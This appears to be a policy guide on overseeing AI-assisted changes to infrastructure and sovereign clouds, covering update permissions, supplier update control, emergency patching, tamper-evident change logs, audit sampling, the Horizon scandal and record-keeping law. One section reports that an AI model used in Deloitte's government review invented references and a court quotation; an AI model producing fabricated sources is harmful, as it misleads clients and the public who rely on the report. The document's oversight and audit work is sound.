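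Simulator results do not replace the other evidence. *LC-Opt* (2025), which models the cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, sets out much the same test stages as those for the chlorine change. So far these stages are only planned, and an operator should not accept a supplier's test plan in place of test results.

### Events that end the permission

**A new model version** ends the permission because the clean record belongs to the old version. Luo and colleagues retrained their AI every day, so a strict rule would have ended its permission daily. For systems that retrain continually, the permission can cover a fixed retraining method and automatic tests that each new version must pass before it takes control. One of Luo and colleagues' tests checked whether the model correctly predicted how a half-degree change in a chiller's target temperature would affect energy use. A new training method,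 a new data source or a failed test would still end the permission.

**Altered equipment** includes existing machines and sensors whose performance or readings have changed. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as dirt and mineral deposits build up, then improve as soon as someone cleans them. In Luo and colleagues' tests, sensors drifted slowly and their readings jumped when staff recalibrated them. The maintenance team needs a copy of the permission because a routine repair can invalidate the evidence behind it.

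The ENEOS accounts show why dates and version numbers matter. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa calls the AI robust because the same control model remained in use after modifications during a shutdown. Its later case study describes a new version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns or different parts of the model, but an auditor could not tell from the published accounts which version the clean record belongs to.

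**Drift in results** is harder to spot because no single event marks it. In joint guidance, CISA lists process models that drift over time as a risk, and NCSC-NZ, New Zealand's national cyber-security centre, calls for continuous testing of AI models. The operator can set a threshold in advance for suspending the permission. If the fallback normally takes over once a week, and the handovers are unrelated, five or more in a week would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time, so five in a week should suspend the permission. The owner should also compare energy use and temperatures with the AI's predictions, since a slow decline may never trigger the fallback.

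A **near miss** is a case where only luck or the last remaining safeguard prevented harm. A refused setting is normal, because the local program is designed to refuse settings. If the program lets a dangerous setting through and a separate alarm catches it, that is a near miss, and the AI should lose direct control the same day.

After any of these events, control passes to the fallback, and the AI can return to giving advice if that is safe. The approver then decides which evidence still applies. A replaced fan may need only a short trial, while a new model version may need the count to restart from zero. Staff should not restore the permission just because the fallback costs more to run.

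### Making the supplier announce model updates

An operator can end a permission after an update only if it knows that the update happened. Suppliers often run the model on their own computers and can change it without touching anything at the plant. The contract should therefore require:

- 30 days' written notice of any change to the model, its standing instructions, its tools or its settings, with a shorter period for urgent security fixes
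- a version number with every output, which changes whenever any of those parts changes
- a test copy of the new version, and the right to keep the old one for at least 90 days while the operator tests
- the same duties for any other company whose model the supplier builds on
- payment by the supplier for retesting and losses after an unannounced update.

Requiring notice only for "material changes" is a poor rule, because the supplier would decide what counts as material. A change that is a small improvement for most customers might alter the settings that one plant depends on.

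The local program can enforce part of this automatically by comparing the version number on each output with the one in the permission, and switching control to the fallback if they differ. An urgent fix would trigger the same switch, so the supplier can repair a security flaw immediately without putting an untested version in control.

The version number shows only what the supplier says is running, so the operator can check for changes each morning by running the AI on 50 saved situations, away from the live equipment, and comparing the answers with earlier ones. If the model's answers normally vary, staff would need to run each situation several times to learn the usual range. An unexplained shift in the answers suspends the permission while the supplier investigates. This check will miss an update that affects only situations outside the 50, so the set should include the storms, sensor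 faults and heavy loads that matter most.

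## Changes made by the supplier of a sovereign cloud

Suppliers also update the underlying cloud, and such an update can undo a decision that the customer made properly. Suppose a health agency has approved the safer firewall rule, which lets one server read the totals for a nightly report. A month later, the supplier updates the firewall software, and the new version applies the same rule to a whole range of addresses. More machines can now reach the database, although it is still in the same building. Nobody has edited the rule, so its fingerprint still matches the signed approval.

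Even when a sovereign cloud stores a government's data locally, the supplier's engineers or an automatic update can change its software from another continent. Locally stored data can also be subject to foreign law. According to Computing's *Microsoft has announced new 'sovereign cloud' services*, the big US cloud companies are subject to the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that a US company controls abroad, and to FISA 702, which covers intelligence gathering on foreigners. The UAE's target of having at least 90% of its agentic AI inside secure government infrastructure does not settle who can change the software, because a supplier can still update systems in a building the government owns.

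### Five kinds of control

| Control | What to ask | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data location | Where does the supplier keep the data, including backups and logs? | Who can log in from elsewhere |
| Staff access | Who can log in, from where and with whose permission? | What an update can do without anyone logging in |
| Encryption keys | Who can unlock the stored data? | Whether altered software could copy data while an application is using it |
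| Software updates | Who decides which version runs, and when? | Who would fix flaws if the supplier stopped sending updates |
| Right to refuse | Can the customer say no and keep the service? | How long the old version stays safe |

Customers tend to expect too much from holding their own encryption keys. Microsoft offers a service that lets customers keep their keys on their own hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices. This protects stored data, and a customer that distrusts an update could withdraw the key. But most applications have to decrypt data to use it, so withdrawing the key would also stop the customer's own service.

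### The customer approves each access request

France has written this arrangement into SecNumCloud, a security qualification for cloud services awarded by ANSSI, the national cyber-security agency. The rules in ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d’informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022) cover cases where support staff need to see a customer's data to solve that customer's problem:

1. The supplier asks for access, and the customer gives or refuses explicit consent.
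2. The supplier confirms that the support worker has passed the required staff checks.
3. If the worker connects from outside the EU, they must go through a secure gateway. Someone who has passed the same checks watches live and can allow, forbid or question each action.
4. The supplier logs everything the worker does as an administrator's action.
5. When the work is finished, the supplier withdraws the access.

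The customer sees each request for access to its data and can veto it, although a refusal may leave the fault unrepaired. To decide sensibly, the customer needs to know which data the worker will see and for how long. Frequent, vague requests would lead to approval fatigue. The consent rule covers only access to the customer's data, so it would not apply to a firewall update that needs no such access.

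### The supplier's local staff supervise access

In June 2025, Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* introduced Data Guardian for its European cloud services. When a Microsoft engineer asks for remote access to a system that stores European customers' data, Microsoft staff in Europe approve the request and watch the work in real time. Tamper-evident logs record the access. Microsoft says the arrangement covers all its commercial cloud services, including Azure and Microsoft 365. An undated product page listed it as "coming soon", so customers should confirm that it is available.

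The supervisors know the systems and can respond at night without waking a customer. However, they work for the company whose engineers they supervise, and that company is subject to US law even if every supervisor lives in Europe. The customer does not approve the engineers' access. Supervising logins also gives the customer no say over updates that software distributes automatically, so a contract has to cover those updates separately.

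### A national operator inspects and releases updates

In this kind of sovereign cloud, a separate company runs the service using a foreign supplier's technology. S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, uses Google's. Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's technology in France, and Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, does the same for the German public sector.

Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* describes how S3NS handles each Google update:

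1. S3NS intercepts the update and sends it to a quarantine environment that contains no customer data.
2. Automated tools open each program file and check it against security criteria.
3. The tools compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's.
4. S3NS decides whether to install the update in the environment that customers use.

S3NS also has access to the source code, which helps its staff audit the software. Of the three, this arrangement gives the strongest control over changes, because Google cannot install an update without S3NS's agreement.

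S3NS updates about five million components a year, or roughly 13,700 a day. Even if all of its nearly 200 employees did nothing but inspect them, each would have almost 70 to inspect every day of the year, so the quality of the inspection depends on the automated checks. Comparing behaviour should reveal an unexpected network connection, but it could miss malicious code that stays inactive until a set date. A government could plant harmless test faults in the quarantine environment and see how many the checks find, as operators can do with human reviewers.

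Inspection also takes time. S3NS told Futurum Group (*S3NS & Sovereignty*) that new Google services used to reach its customers about six months after Google delivered them, and that it now expects a delay of about one month. Thales does not give inspection times for security fixes, describe an emergency route or mention a customer veto.

*Delos Cloud*, a third-party profile from european.cloud, reports that authorities audit and control Delos's updates and that the BSI, Germany's cyber-security agency, monitors data leaving the cloud. The Delos partner adesso also describes the updates as "authority-controlled". Neither is an official account of the procedure, so a German agency should ask which authority decides on updates, how quickly, and whether the agency itself can object.

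| Arrangement | What the customer can see | Who can delay a change | Who can veto it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecNumCloud consent rule | Each request to access its data | The customer, for access only | The customer, for access only |
| Microsoft's Data Guardian | Depends on its right to read the logs | Microsoft's European staff, for access only | Microsoft's European staff, for access only |
| S3NS | Depends on its contract with S3NS | S3NS | S3NS |
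| Delos Cloud | Depends on its contract with Delos | German authorities, by european.cloud's account | German authorities, by european.cloud's account |

These arrangements can be combined. A customer of S3NS, for instance, also has the SecNumCloud right to refuse support staff access to its data.

According to IoT M2M Council's *Thales partners Google to secure cloud in Germany*, Thales and Google are building a German cloud on the same model as S3NS, and each country's cloud will be able to take over from the other after a disaster. The two clouds should install updates at different times, because if both install the same faulty update on the same day, the backup may fail along with the original.

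### What SecNumCloud requires beyond consent

ANSSI's rules also help an auditor check who can make changes. The supplier must give its staff named accounts and make them log in with those accounts before they use a shared technical one. For any part of the service, it must be able to list everyone with access and their rights. It must review those rights and its access policy every year, and review the policy again after any major change that could affect the service. The supplier's administration tools must be separate from the customer's and unreachable from a public network.

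The supplier must keep keys in a secure container or on separate media. This protects them from theft, but it is weaker than giving the customer sole control.

LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards* explains that evaluators work from a grid listing every requirement and the minimum checks for each. According to Thales, a qualified service has an audit every year and a full review every three years. S3NS may install well over ten million components between two full reviews, so a customer cannot treat S3NS's qualification as evidence that any particular update is safe.

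### The EU's sovereignty ratings

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) was used to rate bids to supply cloud services to EU institutions. It has five levels, from SEAL-0, where non-EU companies have exclusive control, to SEAL-4, where the EU has complete control. A bid is rated on eight objectives, and its overall level is the lowest of the eight, much like the worst-score rule for change tiers.

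At SEAL-2 in the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, logs are available, the customer can have critical suppliers audited, and local staff install the software, though they may follow a foreign company's procedures. If that company cuts off access to its technology, the service continues without updates or security fixes. SEAL-3 requires a complete guarantee of continuity and logs recorded in real time in the EU. SEAL-4 also requires audits by European teams and logs that nobody can alter.

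Another criterion in the framework is whether European staff can develop, test and apply security fixes without a non-EU supplier. This is harder to meet than being able to block an update, because an operator that refuses a faulty fix may still need to write a better one.

In April 2026, three of the four winning bids reached SEAL-3, while a consortium that included S3NS reached SEAL-2, according to webhosting.today's *The EU just defined what sovereign cloud means* (2026). The rating covers the whole consortium, so it does not show how S3NS would rate alone. It is compatible with S3NS's French qualification, since a well-run and well-inspected cloud can still depend on a foreign company for security fixes.

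The Commission acknowledges that SEAL-4 is not a realistic standard today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware, and that the ratings rely on bidders' own declarations, which took considerable effort to evaluate. A government that uses the framework should ask for evidence of how the supplier handled a few recent updates.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would turn sovereignty criteria into law. As a proposal it binds nobody, and its wording may change. It would create four assurance levels, with criteria set out in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

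| Level | Who checks compliance | Support and ownership | Software changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The supplier | Support can come from outside the EU, with safeguards | No specific criteria for updates |
| 2 | An independent auditor | Support only from inside the EU | A full list of software components, plus the protections below for non-EU software |
| 3 | An independent auditor | Staff are EU citizens, and no non-EU control unless the Commission has approved the country | As level 2 |
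| 4 | An independent auditor | As level 3, without the exception for approved countries | No non-EU control over design, maintenance or security fixes |

At levels 2 and 3, suppliers that use non-EU software would have to block any remote feature that could seriously disrupt the service, "including during updates". They would also need source-code audits of security-relevant components and a plan for moving to other software if the software's maker failed or a foreign government imposed restrictions.

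Auditors would review compliance every year and have to explain anything they could not check. Suppliers would have to tell the auditor and the national authority as soon as possible about material changes that might affect the audit. Customers could seek compensation for losses caused by a supplier's breach of the rules.

Public bodies would generally have to buy at least level 1, and at least level 2 for activities that help preserve public order. But the assurance criteria do not give individual customers the right to approve or refuse an update, and the duty to report material changes does not require the supplier to tell the customer. Even if the proposal becomes law in this form, a government will need to write those rights into its contracts.

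### What suppliers disclose about AI agents

Thales describes S3NS's inspection as automated but does not say whether AI analyses the code, recommends a decision or installs updates. Amazon's use of an AI agent on a live cloud system became public through press reports about an outage, too late for a customer deciding whether to accept the risk. A government should directly ask every supplier, including the company that supplies the operator's technology, whether it uses AI for these tasks.

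Rules about residence and citizenship also do not fit AI agents well, because agents have neither. Data Guardian relies on supervisors who live in Europe, and level 3 of the proposed Act would require EU citizens. If an engineer in Paris starts an agent whose model runs in Virginia, a supplier could call this access from Paris, even though the model choosing the commands is in the United States and may receive data from the system.

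If an engineer in one place starts an agent that runs in another, the contract should treat the agent's access as coming from both places. The contract should also require the supplier to name each agent that can draft, approve or install changes, and to record the agent separately from the engineer who started it. If the foreign supplier and the national operator each use an agent to handle updates, the customer should ask whether both agents use the same model, since they could then miss the same fault.

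### An urgent security update

In an invented example, a US company sends a national operator a fix for a flaw in the login service that 40 government agencies share. Attackers are already exploiting the flaw elsewhere. The operator can give the fix a full inspection, which takes 72 hours, or use an emergency route, which takes six.

The emergency route could work like this:

1. **Hour 0 to 1.** Staff check the supplier's digital signature and confirm that the update alters only the components listed in the notice.
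2. **Hour 1 to 4.** Automated tools inspect the update in quarantine. Staff test normal logins, try the known attack and rehearse a rollback.
3. **Hour 4 to 6.** The operator's head of operations, or a deputy, approves the update. Staff install it for one agency, then for the rest if no stop condition occurs.
4. **Hour 6 to 72.** Staff complete the full inspection. Until they finish, the login service can connect only to a short list of approved addresses, which limits what a tampered version could send out.
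5. **Hour 72.** The approver keeps the update or orders a rollback.

The full review finishes within the five working days allowed under the general emergency procedure.

Waiting 72 hours accepts the risk that an attacker will use a known flaw. If the chance of a break-in is 0.1% an hour:

- Over 72 hours, it is 1 − 0.999⁷², or about 7.0%.
- Over six hours, it is 1 − 0.999⁶, or about 0.6%.

The emergency route lowers the risk of a break-in by about 6.4 percentage points, but it adds the risk that the update has a serious fault which the short inspection misses and the full one would have caught. If both outcomes are equally harmful, the emergency route is better as long as the added risk is below 6.4%. If a bad update would do ten times as much harm as a break-in, the limit falls to 0.64%. Rolling back the update later would not recover data already sent out.

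If attackers don't know about the flaw, the full inspection is usually the better choice. At a break-in rate of 0.001% an hour, the emergency route gains only about 0.07 percentage points. But the fix can reveal the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions. Once the supplier has released the fix to other customers, the operator should assume attackers are studying it.

A temporary restriction may be safer than either route. The operator could allow logins only from government networks while it completes the full inspection. Staff working from home would lose access for three days, which may be acceptable for an archive but not for a benefits service that the public uses.

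The operator should reserve the emergency route for flaws that attackers are using or could soon use. The national cyber-security agency should decide whether a flaw qualifies, regardless of whether the supplier labels it "critical". If the agency can't answer within an hour, the operator's approver decides and records why.

### Contract terms on changes

The government needs these terms in its contract with the cloud operator, and the operator needs matching terms in its contract with the technology supplier. The time periods are suggestions.

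The supplier gives 30 days' notice of ordinary changes and immediate notice of urgent fixes. The notice lists the altered components, the reason, the expected effects, the rollback steps and any part an AI system played in the change. The duties proposed earlier for AI model updates also apply to models inside the cloud.

The government, or an expert it chooses, can inspect the source code, the finished program files and the full component list, and can test the update away from live data. It also needs a way to confirm that the finished files were built from the source code it inspected, because finding no problems in that code doesn't show that a program built from different code is safe.

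The government receives a copy of every access and update log as it is written. Neither the supplier nor the operator can alter the stored copy. Each entry names the person or AI agent, the approval and the exact version. The supplier cannot withhold entries about the government's own systems on the grounds of confidentiality towards other customers.

One government body can refuse an update on behalf of all the agencies that share the cloud. Giving each agency a veto would be unworkable. If each of 40 agencies had an independent 2% chance of objecting to an update, at least one would object to about 55% of updates (1 − 0.98⁴⁰), and the others would have to wait for security fixes. Individual agencies should still be able to switch off optional features and send objections to the body that decides.

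If the government refuses a change, the supplier must keep the old version working and continue its security fixes for at least 90 days. Without this term, the supplier could make refusal impossible in practice by ending support the next day. The government accepts in writing any risk from delaying a fix, and it cannot blame the supplier for a break-in through a flaw that the government chose to leave open.

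**Exit.** The supplier exports the data in a usable format, helps with the move and lets the operator keep running the last accepted version. SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025) reports that Delos and Microsoft have signed an agreement to keep the service running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud services in Europe, and that Delos and Bleu have agreed to cooperate in a crisis. A customer may be unable to enforce an agreement between its suppliers, so its own contract should repeat the commitments it relies on.

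The exit plan also has to move the government off the cloud before it becomes unsafe to run without fixes. Under the proposed Act, a public body required to change cloud services after a risk assessment would have up to 12 months. If the cloud is safe for only three months without security fixes, a 12-month move exposes the body to growing risk for the other nine. The government can shorten the move by rehearsing it with one agency each year. It can also keep the old cloud safe for longer by securing the right to modify the source code, along with the tools and trained staff to turn it into a working update.

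## Keeping and auditing the record of changes

An auditor often reviews a change months later, when the engineer who requested it has moved to another job and the supplier has replaced the AI model. The record has to be complete enough for the auditor to work out what happened without access to either.

### What an auditor has to reconstruct

Suppose a city loaded new green times in October, and in March an auditor wants to know whether it did so properly.

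| Question | Record that answers it | Easy to lose |
|---|---|---|
| What was the system's state before? | The old settings, read from the live signal controllers | Changes made at the roadside that never reached the planning file |
| Which AI system was involved, and what did it see? | The model version, its standing instructions, the request and the input data | Traffic data that the supplier overwrites |
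| What did it propose? | The original draft | The draft as it was before an engineer edited it |
| How did the proposal do in tests? | Every result, with dates | Failed runs |
| Who approved it, and why? | The signed approval and the reasons | The reasons |
| What did the release software do? | Each command, with its time and the account that sent it | Commands that failed and ran again |
| What was the outcome? | The new settings, the stop-condition readings, complaints and injuries | Anything after the first week |

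The change file contains the answers to most of the first five questions, and the release software's log contains the answer to the sixth. Nobody is automatically responsible for answering the last question, so the operator should name someone to add the outcome to the file.

A version number is useful only if somebody can trace it to a particular model. For systems that are retrained often, the appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests giving every training run and dataset its own identifier. Engineers can then work back from a bad output to the data that may have caused it.

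Even a full technical log can omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from confusion over delegation, oversight and repair, which logs of inputs, outputs and errors don't capture. In the traffic example, the log might show that an engineer approved the plan at 16:52, but it would not show that she had asked why one junction lost four seconds of green light and never got an answer. The operator should keep such questions and any replies with the approval record.

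### Separate names for people and agents

CISA advises operators of industrial plants to log an AI system under an identity clearly distinct from those of ordinary users and machines. An entry for a change to the green times of traffic lights might record that the agent "traffic-07" drafted plan 118 at R. Patel's request, that M. Okafor approved it, and that the release software loaded it at 02:10. If the agent passed part of the work to a second agent, the entry should name both.

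CISA also warns that AI decisions can be difficult to trace or explain, which complicates audits. An auditor who can't explain the model can still judge an approval by checking whether the approver had good grounds for accepting the proposal.

### How chained fingerprints reveal tampering

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a bad change. To make that harder, software can link the entries in a chain by calculating each entry's digital fingerprint from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint.

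This example uses numbers small enough to check by hand. The log records the waterworks' chlorine limit in hundredths of a milligram per litre. Each fingerprint is the remainder after multiplying the previous fingerprint by 10, adding the new limit and dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Day | Limit | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 150 | 0 × 10 + 150 = 150 | 53 |
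| Tuesday | 250 | 53 × 10 + 250 = 780 | 4 |
| Wednesday | 150 | 4 × 10 + 150 = 190 | 93 |

On Tuesday, someone raised the limit to 2.5 milligrams per litre without approval. They restored it on Wednesday, then edited Tuesday's entry to read 170, which looks like a small, permitted change. Tuesday's fingerprint should now be 21 (530 + 170 = 700, remainder 21), but the log still shows 4. If they also change the 4 to 21, Wednesday's fingerprint will no longer match.

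Someone who alters the log can also recalculate every later fingerprint. The log is then consistent again, but it ends in 69 instead of 93, and only somebody who kept the 93 can detect the change. The operator should therefore send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor or regulator at least daily, and more often if an agent makes hundreds of changes an hour.

The toy formula has only 97 possible fingerprints, so about one false entry in 97 would go unnoticed. Real systems use much longer fingerprints. Nobody has yet found two different records that share a fingerprint under SHA-256, a common standard.

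A chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every change. If a faulty sensor reports a safe chlorine level, the chain preserves the wrong reading.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, it requires logging of events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation.

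Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system each to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 12 shares the postponed start date of 2 December 2027, except for AI in products that EU product law already covers, where it will apply from 2 August 2028.

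Six months is too short for a yearly audit. If an auditor reviews 2028 in January 2029, an operator that kept logs only for the minimum period may already have deleted those from before July. The duties also apply to the AI system rather than to the change, so an operator could comply fully with Article 12 and still have no record of why its approver accepted a new chlorine limit.

### Change records for the North American grid

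Grid operators in North America already have to keep evidence of changes to their systems. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The current version of the CIP-010 standard requires an operator to record a baseline for each important computer system, including its software, open network ports and security patches, and to authorise and document any departure from that baseline. For the most critical systems, auditors can choose a range of dates and ask when each change went live, when staff tested it and how they confirmed that the system's security controls still worked.

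A new version takes effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) describes it as one of the revisions that will change daily operations most.

NERC's *CIP-010-5*, the new text, drops the focus on a baseline. Operators must authorise changes that alter the behaviour of cyber-security controls and verify that those controls still work. On the most critical systems, they must also:

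- test the change first, except in defined emergencies, and document the results
- account for any differences between the test system and the real one
- look for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days, as far as the equipment allows, and investigate any they find.

Operators must keep the evidence for three calendar years. FERC (2026) concluded that NERC's arrangements provide enough oversight when an operator claims its equipment cannot meet a requirement.

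Permitted evidence includes a change record that authorises a system to automate changes. A grid operator could probably use a single record of this kind to authorise an AI agent to make many changes. The auditor would then need the agent's own log to find out what it did.

CIP-010 is a security standard, so it would not normally require a record of a new operating setting, such as how much load a line may carry before equipment disconnects it. Other reliability standards may require one. CIP-010's 35-day interval between checks is also long if an agent can make ten changes a minute, because an unauthorised change could stay in place until the next check.

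### The Post Office Horizon scandal

Britain's Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, based on computer records that its own staff had reason to doubt. From 1999, subpostmasters kept their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them.

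*Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015. The article covers the first volume of the public inquiry's findings. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors. He also found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result of what they suffered.

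That volume covers the human harm and compensation. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry will publish the remaining volumes together, and in mid-November 2026 it was still giving the people it criticises a chance to respond. The main authority on the technical facts is therefore a 2019 High Court judgment. Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. In the original Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as though it came from the branch's own counter, so nobody could rely on the branch record alone to tell the subpostmaster's entries from Fujitsu's.

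Defendants also lacked documents that might have cleared them. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and the Post Office resisted handing it over during the civil case. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon and disclose its problems.

The law made this worse for defendants. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. An earlier statute required prosecutors to show that it was, but Parliament repealed that rule and the old presumption returned, as Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*. The Law Commission had assumed that defendants could cope with the burden of producing contrary evidence. Barrister Magazine's *Evidence from computers* calls that burden too onerous and often impossible to meet, which seems plausible for a shopkeeper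 who needed Fujitsu's logs to find the company's mistake.

It is less certain that the presumption caused the convictions. goActuary's *On Trusting Technology* reports no known case in which anyone quoted it against a subpostmaster. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (2024), a law review article, argues that proper disclosure could have prevented the miscarriages of justice without any change to the presumption. A presumption can influence a trial without anyone mentioning it, but the article is right to put disclosure first, because a fairer burden of proof is little help to defendants who never learn that the error log exists.

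The government sought views on reform in January 2025, in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. It still listed this as a closed call for evidence in September 2026, which suggests it had not published a response. According to Computer Weekly, BCS, the professional body for IT, called the presumption increasingly unfit, and the former lawyer Stephen Mason proposed a code of practice for judges and lawyers. The judge in the Horizon trial said there was no simple replacement. Thimbleby (2025), in *A framework to update the Common Law presumption*, goes further and calls for regulation of digital technology and its developers.

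An operator can act without waiting for the law to change. Before blaming a member of staff or a claimant for something in its records, it should check that the log distinguishes that person's actions from those of the supplier and any AI agent. It should then give the person the relevant log entries and lists of known faults and remote changes.

### How long to keep the record

Horizon also shows the problems caused by losing old records. In May 2026, the Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* announced a separate process for claims whose records are incomplete or unavailable. Claimants will sometimes need less evidence than usual, but they must still show that a shortfall probably happened.

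Users of Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting software, face an even longer gap. Flinders reports in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that Lord Arbuthnot argues nobody can expect them to have kept documents for more than 25 years.

The organisation that makes a change should keep the change file while the change is in force and for as long afterwards as anyone could bring a claim. If the file has helped convict someone, the organisation should keep it for that person's lifetime. Raw sensor data takes up far more space, so the operator can delete most of it earlier, but not the data the AI used for its proposal. Data-protection law may require the operator to mask or remove personal details.

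### Auditing a sample of approvals

Most auditors can't read every approval, so they check a sample. If 1% of a year's approvals are defective, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one defective approval. The calculation is the same as the one for an AI's 300 clean changes.

The auditor should decide beforehand what makes a record defective, for example an approver who lacked authority or reasons vague enough to fit any change. The auditor should also choose the sample, since an operator that knows which files will be checked can tidy them first.

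An auditor may sample a defective approval and fail to recognise the defect. If 1% of approvals are defective, an auditor who recognises 70% of defects has an 88% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 (1 − 0.993³⁰⁰), compared with 95% for an auditor who recognises them all. At 70% recognition, the auditor would need to sample 427 approvals to reach 95%.

Auditors need to treat rare but dangerous changes separately because a random sample can miss them. Suppose an operator makes 20,000 approvals a year, of which 40 are in tier 4. A random sample of 300 has about a 55% chance of including none of the 40, so the auditor should read all 40 and sample the rest.

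For each approval in the sample, the auditor should:

1. recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the signed one
2. check that the approver had the power to approve a change of that kind and size
3. score the change again without looking at the original tier
4. confirm that the tests came after the last edit and that someone other than the drafter ran them
5. compare the approver's reasons with the file, and the signing time with the time they opened it
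6. compare the expected effects with the outcome.

This procedure cannot find changes that nobody approved, because they are not on the list of approvals. The auditor therefore needs a second sample, drawn from changes found in the live system. They can compare a January backup with a December one, pick some of the differences and ask for the approval for each.

If the auditor finds three defective approvals among 300, the best estimate of the defect rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For 20,000 approvals, that is between 40 and 580 defective ones. Knowing the cause of the defects is usually more useful than knowing the rate. If the same manager signed all three in one afternoon, the auditor should read everything else that manager signed that day.

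### Who should do the audit

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Weakest, because the operator employs them | Daily access to staff, logs and live systems | Frequent samples and quick corrections |
| Regulator | Separate from the operator, though it may rely on the operator's own reports | Legal powers over records and sites, within its field | Safety or security rules across a whole industry |
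| National audit office | Strongest, because it reports to the legislature | Wide access to government records, less to private companies | Whether a government programme works and is worth its cost |
| Hired consultancy | Depends on who hires it and who can edit its report | Whatever the contract allows | Specialist tests that the others cannot do |

Internal auditors should report to the board or an audit committee, not to the head of operations, who approves the tier 3 changes they examine. In Britain, ministers can't direct the head of the National Audit Office, but the law bars the office from questioning the merits of a policy. It could report that the benefits rule stopped the wrong payments, but not that stopping payments is a bad way to deal with mismatched addresses.

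An operator with hazardous equipment needs both internal auditors and a regulator. The auditors might notice within a week that an agent is using an engineer's login, and the regulator can act if the board ignores the finding. Neither can do much if the supplier keeps the only complete log, so they too must have access to the log copies that the contract requires.

### False references in Deloitte's review

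Assessors also use AI, and they can make the same mistakes as the people they assess. Australia's employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that enforces welfare rules for jobseekers, a system that had unlawfully cancelled some people's payments. The department published the review in July 2025.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that Deloitte's report cited publications that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and it agreed to refund part of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

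The department may be right. One of the review's main criticisms was that nobody could properly trace the system's rules to the legislation, and false references elsewhere in the report do not disprove that. But the report was meant to provide assurance, and the false references leave readers unable to tell which statements a person had checked.

A client can catch false references with little effort by checking a random sample. If one reference in ten is false, opening 29 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The contract should also require assessors to disclose their use of AI before they start, and to name a person who has read each source. An AI tool can help an auditor search 20,000 approvals for unusual signing times, but a person should examine the approvals it flags and a random sample of the rest.

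When AI summarises evidence, its omissions are harder to catch than its inventions. In July 2026, the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* announced that police will use AI to review and summarise evidence. The case for this is strong, because an average fraud case contains more than four million documents. But if the tool misses a document like Fujitsu's error log, the defendant has no false reference to look up that would reveal the error. Police could test the tool the way operators test reviewers, by planting relevant documents and counting how many it finds.

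### What to publish

Rudge could find the false references because the department had published the review. That is a good reason to publish records of AI-assisted changes, since outsiders may notice what the operator and its auditors missed. People affected by a rule change also need to know about it before they can object.

However, an intruder who read the full record of a firewall change would learn which server to attack. Entries that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. For example, a year of maintenance records might reveal which waterworks still use an old controller with a known flaw. The AI Act partly addresses this risk by requiring high-risk systems in critical infrastructure to be registered nationally instead of in the EU-wide database.

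The operator can decide separately for each part of the record:

| Example change | Publish | Withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits rule | The full rule, its exceptions, the test results and the number of people flagged | Personal details |
| Firewall rule | That an agency changed outside access to health data, and whether it passed review | Addresses, software versions and the rule itself |
| Green times | Minimum crossing times, the junctions affected and the results | Login details and how to reach the controllers |
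| Chlorine limit | The limit, the reason for it and water-quality results | The controller's model, the network layout and sensor faults that staff have not yet fixed |

Publishing the benefits rule's 30-day threshold may help a few people cheat, but it also lets honest claimants correct a wrong address before it causes trouble. The firewall's technical details, which the public has little use for, would greatly help an attacker.

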